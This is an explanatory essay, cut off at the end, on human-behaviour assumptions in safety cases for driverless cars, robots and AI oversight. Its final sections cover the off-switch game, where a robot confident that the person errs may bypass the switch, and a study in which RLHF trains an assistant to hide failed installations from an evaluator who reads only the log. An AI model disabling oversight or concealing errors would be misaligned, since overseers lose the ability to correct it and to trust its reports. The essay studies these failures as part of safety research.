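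Virtual reality avoids this danger. In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), participants turned to face the road when a driverless car was 30 metres away and crossed when they thought it was safe. The car braked moderately, braked hard or did not yield, and in some trials other virtual pedestrians stepped out with varying boldness. Such an experiment could measure how much a change in braking shifts people's paths, and whether one person stepping out leads others to follow. But participants know the car cannot hurt them, so they may respond differently on a real street.

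A limit on how far people shift may also be the wrong kind of limit, because pedestrians decide whether to cross or wait. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) describes an experiment in which people crossed between two approaching vehicles. When the second vehicle yielded, the crossings split cleanly into early ones, which began before it had slowed to two-thirds of its initial speed, and late ones, which began after. If slightly gentler braking makes somebody wait instead of crossing at 1.4 m/s, after three seconds that person is 4.2 metres from where they would have been. Near the threshold between crossing and waiting, an arbitrarily small change in the car's driving can have this effect, so no finite β covers it.

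It may be easier to limit how many people change their behavior. If the new plan alters at most 2% of encounters, coverage falls by at most two percentage points, from 95% to 93%, no matter how much those encounters change. A developer could estimate this share by randomly alternating between two driving styles and comparing how people walk. The estimate would apply only to the two styles tested.

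### Three methods from 2026

Rahaman and colleagues assume that the car can observe a quantity, such as traffic density, that indicates how people's behaviour has changed. They train a generative network to produce artificial prediction errors for each value of that quantity, and the car calibrates its tube on these errors while driving. It then widens the tube to allow for differences between the artificial errors and real ones. The developer needs some real data from the new conditions or similar ones to estimate these differences.

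The researchers tested this in a simulated corridor with two other moving agents, using the agents' average sideways speed as the observed quantity. The widened tubes met the 90% coverage target in all ten test settings, with almost no safety violations. Artificial errors without the extra widening were not enough when the car planned its whole path in advance. The researchers leave shifts caused by the car's own behaviour to future work, so this method suits a move to a busier street better than a change in driving style.

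*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) limits the average size of errors instead of their frequency. The robot computes a safety score from its distance to each person and how fast that distance is changing. Conformal risk control sets a margin so that errors in this score exceed it by at most 0.01 on average, aside from a correction for data that are not exchangeable. A neural network then adjusts the margin to the situation.

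An average excess of 0.01 implies only that the chance of an excess above 1 is at most 1%. For a 99% chance of safety, the theorem therefore requires an extra margin of 1, on a scale where the squared minimum distance is also 1. The algorithm Gonzales and colleagues list for driving the robot has no step that adds this margin.

The paper reports that the robot "does not exactly meet" its 99% target and attributes this to errors in the network that sets the margin. In 100 head-on encounters, the robot collided in 2.0% and violated its safety constraint in 15%. In 500 runs among simulated crowds, the figures were 3.0% and 53.2%. Rates this high are compatible with a narrow miss because the target applies to every tenth of a second. A head-on run has 80 such steps, so if the steps were independent, a robot that met the target exactly would still violate the constraint in 55% of runs. A certifier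 should therefore be more concerned about the target than about how narrowly the robot missed it. The model of people also comes from recordings with no robot present, so the method does not address how people react to the robot.

Santjoko and colleagues use a network to estimate whether each nearby pedestrian is responding to the robot. The robot follows a cautious driving policy and adds a learned, bolder adjustment only near people who respond. A policy that lacked these estimates and was trained only among people who made way for the robot collided in 40% of runs among people who ignored it.

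The estimates were right 84.8% of the time in simulation. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, balanced accuracy, which gives responsive and unresponsive people equal weight, was only 73.0%. In the trials with a real robot, the researchers supplied the correct labels, so those trials did not test the estimates. Some simulated people switched at random between responding and not responding, but none switched because of how the robot had treated them.

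| Method | What it assumes about people | Guarantee | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahaman and colleagues | An observable quantity indicates how they behave | Chosen coverage, if the bound on the remaining difference holds | 90% coverage target met in ten settings |
| Gonzales and colleagues | They behave much as in the calibration data | Chance of safety at each step, lost in practice through the network's errors | Collisions in 3.0% of crowd runs, against 38.8% for a method that ignores uncertainty |
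| Santjoko and colleagues | Their movements reveal whether they respond to the robot | None | Paths 16.7% shorter than with the cautious policy, but collisions in 4.0% of runs instead of 1.6% |

For certification, the method by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues has an advantage over all three because it includes a number for how strongly people may respond to the car, which someone can try to refute. The adaptive robot took shorter paths and may be more useful in a crowd, but it had more than twice as many collisions.

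### The argument that people will exploit cautious cars

Pedestrians may also change their behaviour because of what they have learned about driverless cars in general. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossings as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. Pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. Driverless cars are cautious by design, so pedestrians can "cross with impunity", provided that the car can see them and has room to brake (Millard-Ball, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Planetizen).

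Suppose a pedestrian considers being hit 10,000 times as bad as having to wait. Crossing is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times and driverless cars once in 100,000, this pedestrian waits for human drivers but steps out in front of driverless cars, so the safer cars encounter more people in the road.

This conflicts with the assumption behind the original planner. Lindemann and colleagues expect pedestrians to behave as usual if the car drives conservatively, whereas Millard-Ball argues that conservative driving changes their behavior. Both could be right over different periods. One encounter with a cautious car may not change a pedestrian's path, but after a year of such encounters the pedestrian might learn to step out.

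That would be a serious problem for the method that starts with a wide radius, because its mathematics assumes that people respond only to the car's current plan. If they also remember earlier plans, the cautious first rounds could teach them that the car always stops, and they would still expect it to stop in later rounds, when it drives less cautiously.

Millard-Ball's argument is based on a model of incentives, not on observations of pedestrians. It also assumes that people can recognise a driverless car. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that, while human drivers share the road, people may be unable to tell which cars are driverless and may wait to be sure.

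### Evidence from experiments and streets

The evidence on whether people trust driverless cars enough to exploit them is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including an online survey of 589 people in China in which those who trusted driverless cars more were more willing to cross in front of them. But in a virtual-reality experiment with 20 participants in Leeds, people who thought the vehicle was driverless were less likely to cross, and trust had no significant effect. The time gap and whether the car yielded mattered most. The survey measured what people said they would do, and the experiment was small, so the question remains open. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024) notes that few studies have asked pedestrians how they expect their crossing behaviour to change.

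The evidence is clearer that people respond to what an individual car does. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants pressed a button when they would start to cross. When a yielding car displayed a moving pedestrian icon, they pressed it when the car was 9.69 metres away on average, compared with 6.17 to 7.13 metres for yielding cars with other displays or none. When a car that was not going to yield flashed an icon identifying it as driverless, slightly more participants indicated that they would cross in front of it.

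These results expose a gap in the sensitivity bound, which measures a change of plan by the difference in the car's controls, such as speed and steering. Adding a display changes none of these, so the bound allows for no reaction, yet people started to cross when the car was about three metres farther away. A safety case would have to treat displays, and perhaps the car's appearance, as part of the driving policy.

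*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) likewise reports that displays led people to decide faster and start crossing earlier in several experiments, although people still relied on the car's movement. In five of the studies (16%), the car slowed down in every trial. Participants in such a study can learn that the car always slows down, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would act around a car that might not.

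Driverless cars do not always yield to pedestrians as Millard-Ball's model assumes. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a test in which the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen of Waymo's driverless taxis failing to stop at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco within a week. Anyone who regularly sees this has a reason not to step out. This is one person's experience at one crossing, but it shows that a company can weaken the incentive to exploit its cars by making them yield less often.

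Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that they now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery van. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, an engineering professor saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says it wants its cars to blend in and be more predictable. A policy change like this could invalidate the margins of a predictor calibrated on encounters with the older, gentler cars.

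There is less evidence about robot arms. The six-person trial of SARA shield compared the arm's output, not people's movements, and was too short to show what people do after months of working with an arm that always stops.

A software update that makes cars drive more assertively would be a good opportunity to measure how pedestrians adapt. To measure their immediate reaction, the company could send the update to a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare how pedestrians respond to the two groups at the same crossings. Pedestrians who meet both kinds of car may form a single opinion of them, so to measure what people learn, the company would have to update all its cars in a district together, stagger the updates across districts, and keep recording pedestrians' responses for months.

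## Assumed road-user behaviour in the rules for driverless cars

Regulators have to decide which cars may drive on public roads before anyone knows how pedestrians will adapt to them. One approach is to write down the behaviour that a car must be ready for, as the robot standards do with the walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The best-known attempt for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it as a mathematical model that anyone can inspect. All three authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

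### How far to stay behind another car

RSS sets a minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car ahead and ρ is the response time. During that time, the car behind might still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

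Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The car behind covers 10.25 metres while responding, reaches 21 m/s and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 40.4 metres. Changing only B gives these results:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Minimum distance | Gap in time |
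|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | 0.8 s |
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 s |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 2.3 s |
| Stops instantly | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

If a developer assumes 6 m/s² and the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², a car that responds as slowly and brakes as gently as the formula allows will hit the car ahead at about 8 m/s. Braking harder could prevent the collision, but the car's safety would then depend on braking that the rule doesn't require. The last row covers a car that runs into a stationary lorry. A developer who allowed for that would leave gaps so large that other drivers would keep filling them.

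*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars following the RSS distance rule don't collide with the car ahead. Like the proof for SARA shield, this one assumes that other people's behaviour stays within set limits. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as drawing a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and where that line falls depends on what a society accepts. Recordings can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but not how much of that risk a society should accept.

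### Behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, applies the same approach to a wider set of traffic situations. For each one, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how fast they may go or how hard they may brake. These are "reasonably foreseeable" limits, which need not cover everything that is physically possible. For pedestrians, the assumptions include their top speed and how they may change direction. The standard does not set the values, so the developer chooses them unless a regulator does.

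The developer therefore chooses the assumed pedestrian speed that determines how fast its own car may drive. Suppose a car passes a row of parked vehicles, and somebody could emerge one metre to the side of its path. The car takes 0.2 seconds to respond and brakes at 8 m/s². To be sure of stopping before the person reaches its path, it can drive at no more than 7.6 mph if people walk out at 1.6 m/s, or 2.4 mph if they run out at 3 m/s.

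No taxi company could drive past every parked car at 2.4 mph, so a developer has to assume that people rarely run out, or that they do so only in certain places. A limit on how fast people move cannot express this assumption about how often they run out.

### Checking the assumptions after release

UL 4600, a standard that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, with evidence for the assumptions behind it and an independent assessment. After release, the developer must keep checking the claims against what happens on the road, using measures called safety performance indicators. For example, if the safety case claims that people run out from behind parked vehicles at most once in 100,000 passes, the developer counts how often they do, and a higher rate disproves the claim even if the car has not hit anyone.

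The two standards can work together, with IEEE 2846 supplying a list of assumptions and UL 4600 requiring evidence for them. UL 4600 suits rare behaviour better because it lets a certifier discover that an assumed number is wrong before anyone is hurt, provided the developer has chosen the right things to count.

The United Nations' new rules for driverless cars also use safety cases. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle-standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They require a car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. One text is a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and the other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the second text, lists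 a safety management system, virtual, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting after release. According to a meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, both texts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The start date is uncertain, but the UN Regulation should enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments is dated 30 July 2026, still calls the text a draft and quotes the clause on governments' objections. The underlying treaty gives governments six months to object. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected date of late July 2026.

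Once it applies, much will depend on what a competent human driver would do, and a collision in California has already led to a dispute about that.

### A child crossing in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the car and the school. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, walked towards its front and crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

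Unlike the car in the Tempe crash, the taxi had nobody on board who could have taken over. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the taxi was only about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph zone. The girl came from the taxi's left and was near its right headlight when it hit her, so she had almost got clear.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the federal regulator's notice opening its own investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB says it was in the queue. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

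Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo calls the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system. The NTSB's preliminary facts confirm the 17 mph and the braking, but don't give an impact speed.

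### The driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo uses a computer model of an attentive driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), to judge whether its car drove well enough. NIEON represents a driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger. It is separate from the model of pedestrians that the car uses to decide how to drive. If NIEON reacts too slowly, Waymo may release a car that should have failed the test.

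*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses NIEON before it sends out cars without drivers. Engineers simulate situations in which another road user does something surprising. The car has to do at least as well as NIEON overall in each group of similar situations, but not in every situation. Waymo does not weight the situations by how often they occur, so the result is not an estimate of the crash rate. Waymo also uses other tests to decide whether a car is ready.

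NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. Waymo's researchers published the details for conflicts with a vehicle ahead. They took 36 crashes and near-crashes from recordings of everyday driving, in which the driver was unimpaired and watching the road. From the video, they marked when the first surprising sign appeared and when it was clear that the gap was closing. The best-fitting line was

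response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × time between the two marks

A line fitted to 36 cases predicts that a driver responds after 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and after 1.1 seconds if it takes a second to become clear. The researchers checked the line against four simulator studies with average response times from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, and it predicted the differences better than a single fixed time would. But in the original 36 cases the correlation was 0.55, so the line explains only about 30% of the variation in drivers' response times.

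In the Santa Monica collision, small differences in response time have a large effect on the modelled impact speed. If the taxi and the modelled driver both brake at 8 m/s², the modelled driver must start braking about a quarter of a second later than the taxi to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph. Another 0.15 seconds of delay would mean hitting her at the full 17 mph. Waymo's statement gives no range around the 14 mph estimate and omits the response time the model used for a running child.

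In other ways, NIEON is a demanding standard. It assumes a driver who is always attentive, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human is. The model also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses only the best result, although a real driver has to choose one.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with either a Waymo car or NIEON. In the 16 simulations where the Waymo car had to brake or swerve urgently, it avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The Waymo car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. This suggests that an attentive driver could have prevented many of these deaths, and that the Waymo car is at least as good in an emergency. But Waymo built the car, NIEON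 and the simulation, and a lead of two collisions in 16 is small.

### Whether a careful driver would have been slower

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict, for instance by slowing down where parked vehicles block the view, and avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. NIEON covers only collision avoidance and takes everything the Waymo car did before the conflict as given, including its speed. In the Santa Monica comparison, the attentive human was assumed to be driving at 17 mph because the taxi was.

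Philip Koopman, a car-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the main technical contributor to UL 4600, considers this the crucial gap. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. He writes that a child appearing between vehicles at school drop-off is "not an exotic, unexpected event". Such a driver would have slowed down earlier or taken another route, he told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026). In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

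By a rough calculation, the taxi would have stopped before reaching her if it had been doing 15.9 mph or less and had braked at the same point and just as hard. With constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. The taxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. It would have stopped in time at 15 mph, the speed limit on the stretch of road it had left 12 metres earlier. A human driver who had slowed to 10 mph would also have stopped in time, even with NIEON's slower response.

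This calculation looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because in many crashes a slightly lower speed would have been enough. But Koopman's argument doesn't depend on hindsight, because the school, the time of day and the queue of cars were all there before the girl appeared, and the taxi had just stopped at the school.

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* includes a reasonable argument in Waymo's defence, that its cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people who drive through school zones. The taxi was 8 mph below the limit, but it may have been driving slowly because of the queue, or it may still have been accelerating after the turn. The NTSB's preliminary facts do not settle this, but Waymo's records of the car's target speed probably would.

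Waymo's closest answer is a newer reference driver called ReD, which it developed with Delft University of Technology and introduced in June (Waymo, 2026). ReD can model how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict. It keeps predicting what other road users might do and changes its plan when events become too surprising. In principle, engineers could use it to estimate how fast a careful driver would have approached the queue.

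The published tests don't yet support that use. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested the model in three situations, each with one other car: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming car that crosses into the lane, and a car that turns right without giving way. They adjusted the settings by hand to match human drivers in the first two. In the third, the same settings gave median response times generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. They leave two things to future work, both of which were part of the Santa Monica case: several road users hidden behind objects, and how drivers notice a pedestrian stepping into the road.

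ReD also shows why a realistic driver model is not automatically a good standard. When the oncoming car crossed the lane at a medium angle, most people in the simulator study crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. The model matched human behaviour there, but using it as the pass mark would excuse a driverless car that crashed too. That may be fair if even careful drivers can't escape. Using such a model as the standard outside a school would be much less fair if the drivers in the data usually drove too fast.

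On the published evidence, Waymo's comparison supports the claim that its car braked sooner than an attentive human would have from the same speed, but not the broader claim that a careful human would have hit the girl harder. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, a question the model leaves out.

### Pedestrian crashes per mile

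Waymo can also point to its overall record, which does include the effect of approach speed. A car that slows down near schools has fewer emergencies, which lowers its crash rate regardless of how the company models human drivers. Waymo's *New Study* announces a journal paper that compares its cars with human drivers across 11 types of crash. On its public safety page, Waymo reports 92% (48) fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than average drivers would have had over the same distance.

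These two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 52 such crashes and Waymo's cars had about four. A heading on the page gives the distance driven in Phoenix and San Francisco as more than 50 million miles, but the table lists 95 million. Waymo's rate is therefore about one pedestrian injury crash per 12 to 24 million miles, and the human rate is about one per 1 to 2 million.

Because there were only four crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 80% and 98%, allowing for chance alone. Even 80% would be a large improvement, and this evidence is more direct than any test on recorded pedestrians could provide. But the comparison is with average drivers, and Scanlon and colleagues point out that human crash data include people who were drunk, drowsy or distracted. A driverless car can be much safer than that average and still be less careful than a good driver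 in some places.

The total is also weak evidence about any one kind of rare behaviour. Suppose that children running out near schools account for one of the 52 crashes expected of human drivers. If Waymo's cars were three times as dangerous as humans in that situation, it would account for three of their four crashes, and the overall reduction would still be 92%. Deaths are rarer still. If human drivers killed one pedestrian per 400 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 1.2 billion miles without killing one to show with 95% confidence that they did better.

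Past mileage may also become less relevant. The taxi in Santa Monica used Waymo's fifth-generation system, and a total that combines several versions doesn't exactly describe any one of them. If pedestrians learn to step out in front of cautious cars, or the cars become more assertive, safety results over the next 50 million miles could differ from those over the last 50 million.

Regulators could learn about rare behaviour sooner by counting encounters as well as crashes. For every trip past a school at drop-off time, the company could report the car's speed, how close it passed to places where a child could be hidden, and whether it could have stopped if a child had run out. Reports from a thousand such trips would show how cautiously the cars drive near schools, even if no child ran into the road.

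## Learning what people want from a model of how they choose

Some schemes for controlling AI systems rely on people's choices to keep the system safe. A person might veto what the system proposes, or train it by picking the better of two answers. The system can learn from those choices only if it has a model of how people choose, so it needs a human model for a different reason than a driverless car does.

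### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot's objective is to produce as much value as possible for the person, but it is unsure what one of its possible actions is worth to them. Call that value U, which is negative if the action does harm. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. The person receives these values:

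| Robot's move | Person presses the switch | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once amounts to disabling the switch. A rational person who knows U presses the switch only when U is negative, so waiting produces U if U is positive and 0 otherwise. For every possible U, this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. The same must then be true on average, whatever probabilities the robot gives to the values of U:

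E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot assigns some probability to both a positive and a negative U, waiting is strictly better than acting at once. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance to the action being worth 10 and a 20% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

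### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e. If the person errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2, and the robot does better by ignoring them, which is worth 4. The two options are worth the same when e is one third.

The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the less it gains by waiting for the person to decide. If it is 95% sure, it does better by acting without waiting when the person errs more than 9.5% of the time. At 99%, the limit is about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only when the person is perfectly rational. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

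These calculations use the robot's own probabilities, both for U and for the person's mistakes. If the person in the first example errs only 5% of the time but the robot assumes 40%, the robot bypasses a switch that would have raised the average value from 4 to 7.4. A robot that is confident in a wrong estimate of U is more worrying, because it has the least reason to wait when the switch is most needed. It may also count the person's correct vetoes as mistakes, and so learn to trust the person less.

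A person's overall error rate doesn't determine the value of waiting for them either. Someone who allows every action is wrong 20% of the time in the first example, and waiting for them is worth 4, the same as acting at once. Someone who stops every bad action and a quarter of the good ones is also wrong 20% of the time, but waiting for them is worth 6. A certifier would need separate counts of bad actions allowed and good actions stopped.

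Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who follows a version of the Boltzmann model from the drone experiments, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If this person lets through 27% of actions worth −1, they let through only 0.7% of actions worth −5. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

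σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

Waiting can therefore be worthwhile only if the person is, on average, more likely to approve better actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and calls the normal and Boltzmann assumptions typically unrealistic. The most doubtful assumption is that serious mistakes are rare, since a serious flaw in a long computer program can be harder to spot than a spelling mistake.

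Making the robot less certain would make it wait more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their game has only one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information about U. They note that if the robot could learn about U in other ways, it might have a reason to disable the switch first and decide later.

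### From choices to values

The robot in the game starts with probabilities for U. In practice, developers often estimate what people value from choices those people have already made. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a program that scores outputs, called a reward function, to predict those comparisons. They then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores.

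The Boltzmann model converts how often people choose one answer over another into how much more they value it. If β is 1 and 73% of choices favour answer A over answer B, A is worth 1 unit more. If 88% favour A, the difference is 2 units. If β is 2, both differences are half as large, but the ranking of answers stays the same.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same kind of inference from a sequence of actions instead of comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the human model still allow a correct inference, assuming unlimited data. They found that the Boltzmann model identifies the best behaviour as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one, even if the other probabilities are wrong. It recovers the full ranking of behaviours only if it has no error other than a wrong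 β. If the model instead assumes that people always act optimally, any error can make the inference wrong.

A learner that uses this model can still work out what people want if their mistakes are random, but not if they usually make the same mistake. For example, if a novice driver usually brakes too late, the learner will infer that the driver wants to stop further down the road.

### A small error in how people value the future

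The standard models also need the right discount factor, which expresses how much less a person values a reward when it comes one step later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in this factor, or in the model of how actions change the world, can make the learned reward badly wrong. On their scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the learned and the true reward can reach about 0.5, where the two have almost nothing in common.

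For example, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and considers a reward function that gives 900 points for entering a certain room and deducts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.90, the later penalty is discounted to 900, so the two cancel, and the person's behaviour gives the learner no reason to reject this function. If the person's real factor is 0.91, the penalty is discounted to 910, and each visit to the room counts as a loss of 10 points. If everything else the person cares about is worth 1 or 2 points, a robot using this function would give up several of those things to avoid a harmless room.

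This is a worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out strange reward functions in advance could prevent it, but they warn that the true reward must be among those that remain. The theorem also concerns people acting step by step, and a person's discount factor probably matters much less when they compare two finished answers.

### When a better human model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, but its first result is negative. It proves that, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering, two human models can be almost identical in every situation and still lead to very different inferred rewards. The two models in the proof differ only in the probabilities of the exact actions recorded, which are the only actions the learner uses.

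They consider such a bias unlikely in real people and prove that two conditions exclude it. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, roughly means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely does not become more likely again. Under these conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

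where c measures how strongly the second condition holds, and the error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Halving the error in the human model then halves the limit on the error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged how their actions worked, and then on recordings of ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the learner's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the learned reward fell as the model improved, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

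In the game, though, the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. With so little to learn, one value plausibly fits the recordings best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best fit, as in the room with the cancelling rewards. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions, because two functions can be close together and still rank all behaviours in opposite orders.

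The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Improving the human model is likely to help a developer who needs to learn only one or two numbers. A language model's reward function, by contrast, is usually a large neural network, and many settings of its parameters can fit the same choices equally well. Anyone citing the hopeful bound in a safety case would have to show that its conditions hold, and Hong and colleagues warn that relying on it when they don't could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

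### Evaluators who see only part of the work

People can also choose sensibly and still mislead the learner because they did not see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software while a human evaluator reads only the log. The assistant first installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, or try to install a second package, CUDA, with error messages on or off.

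In their example, installing only the driver is worth 1 and installing both is worth 11. If CUDA fails and the log shows it, the value is −4. Suppose that hiding the failure costs another 5, making it −9. A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the assistant stopped there or that it hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure has a 20% chance values this log at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. If the CUDA installation works half the time, the averages are:

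| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −1 |
| Tries CUDA with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 1 | 5 |

Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator's preferences reflect what really happened, so it trains the assistant to hide errors. Hiding them stops increasing the assistant's reward only when the evaluator believes that more than half of the logs showing no errors conceal a failure.

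More suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 30% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure 60% of the time values the short log at −5. A visible attempt then looks better than stopping, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation with errors shown, even though this is worth 0.5 on average and stopping is worth 1.

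Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to make a good impression. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any worse policy that training selects over the truly best one must show at least one of the two.

The proof assumes that evaluators choose according to the Boltzmann model, an assumption Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. Real evaluators have made similar mistakes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the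 models' answers and programs.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

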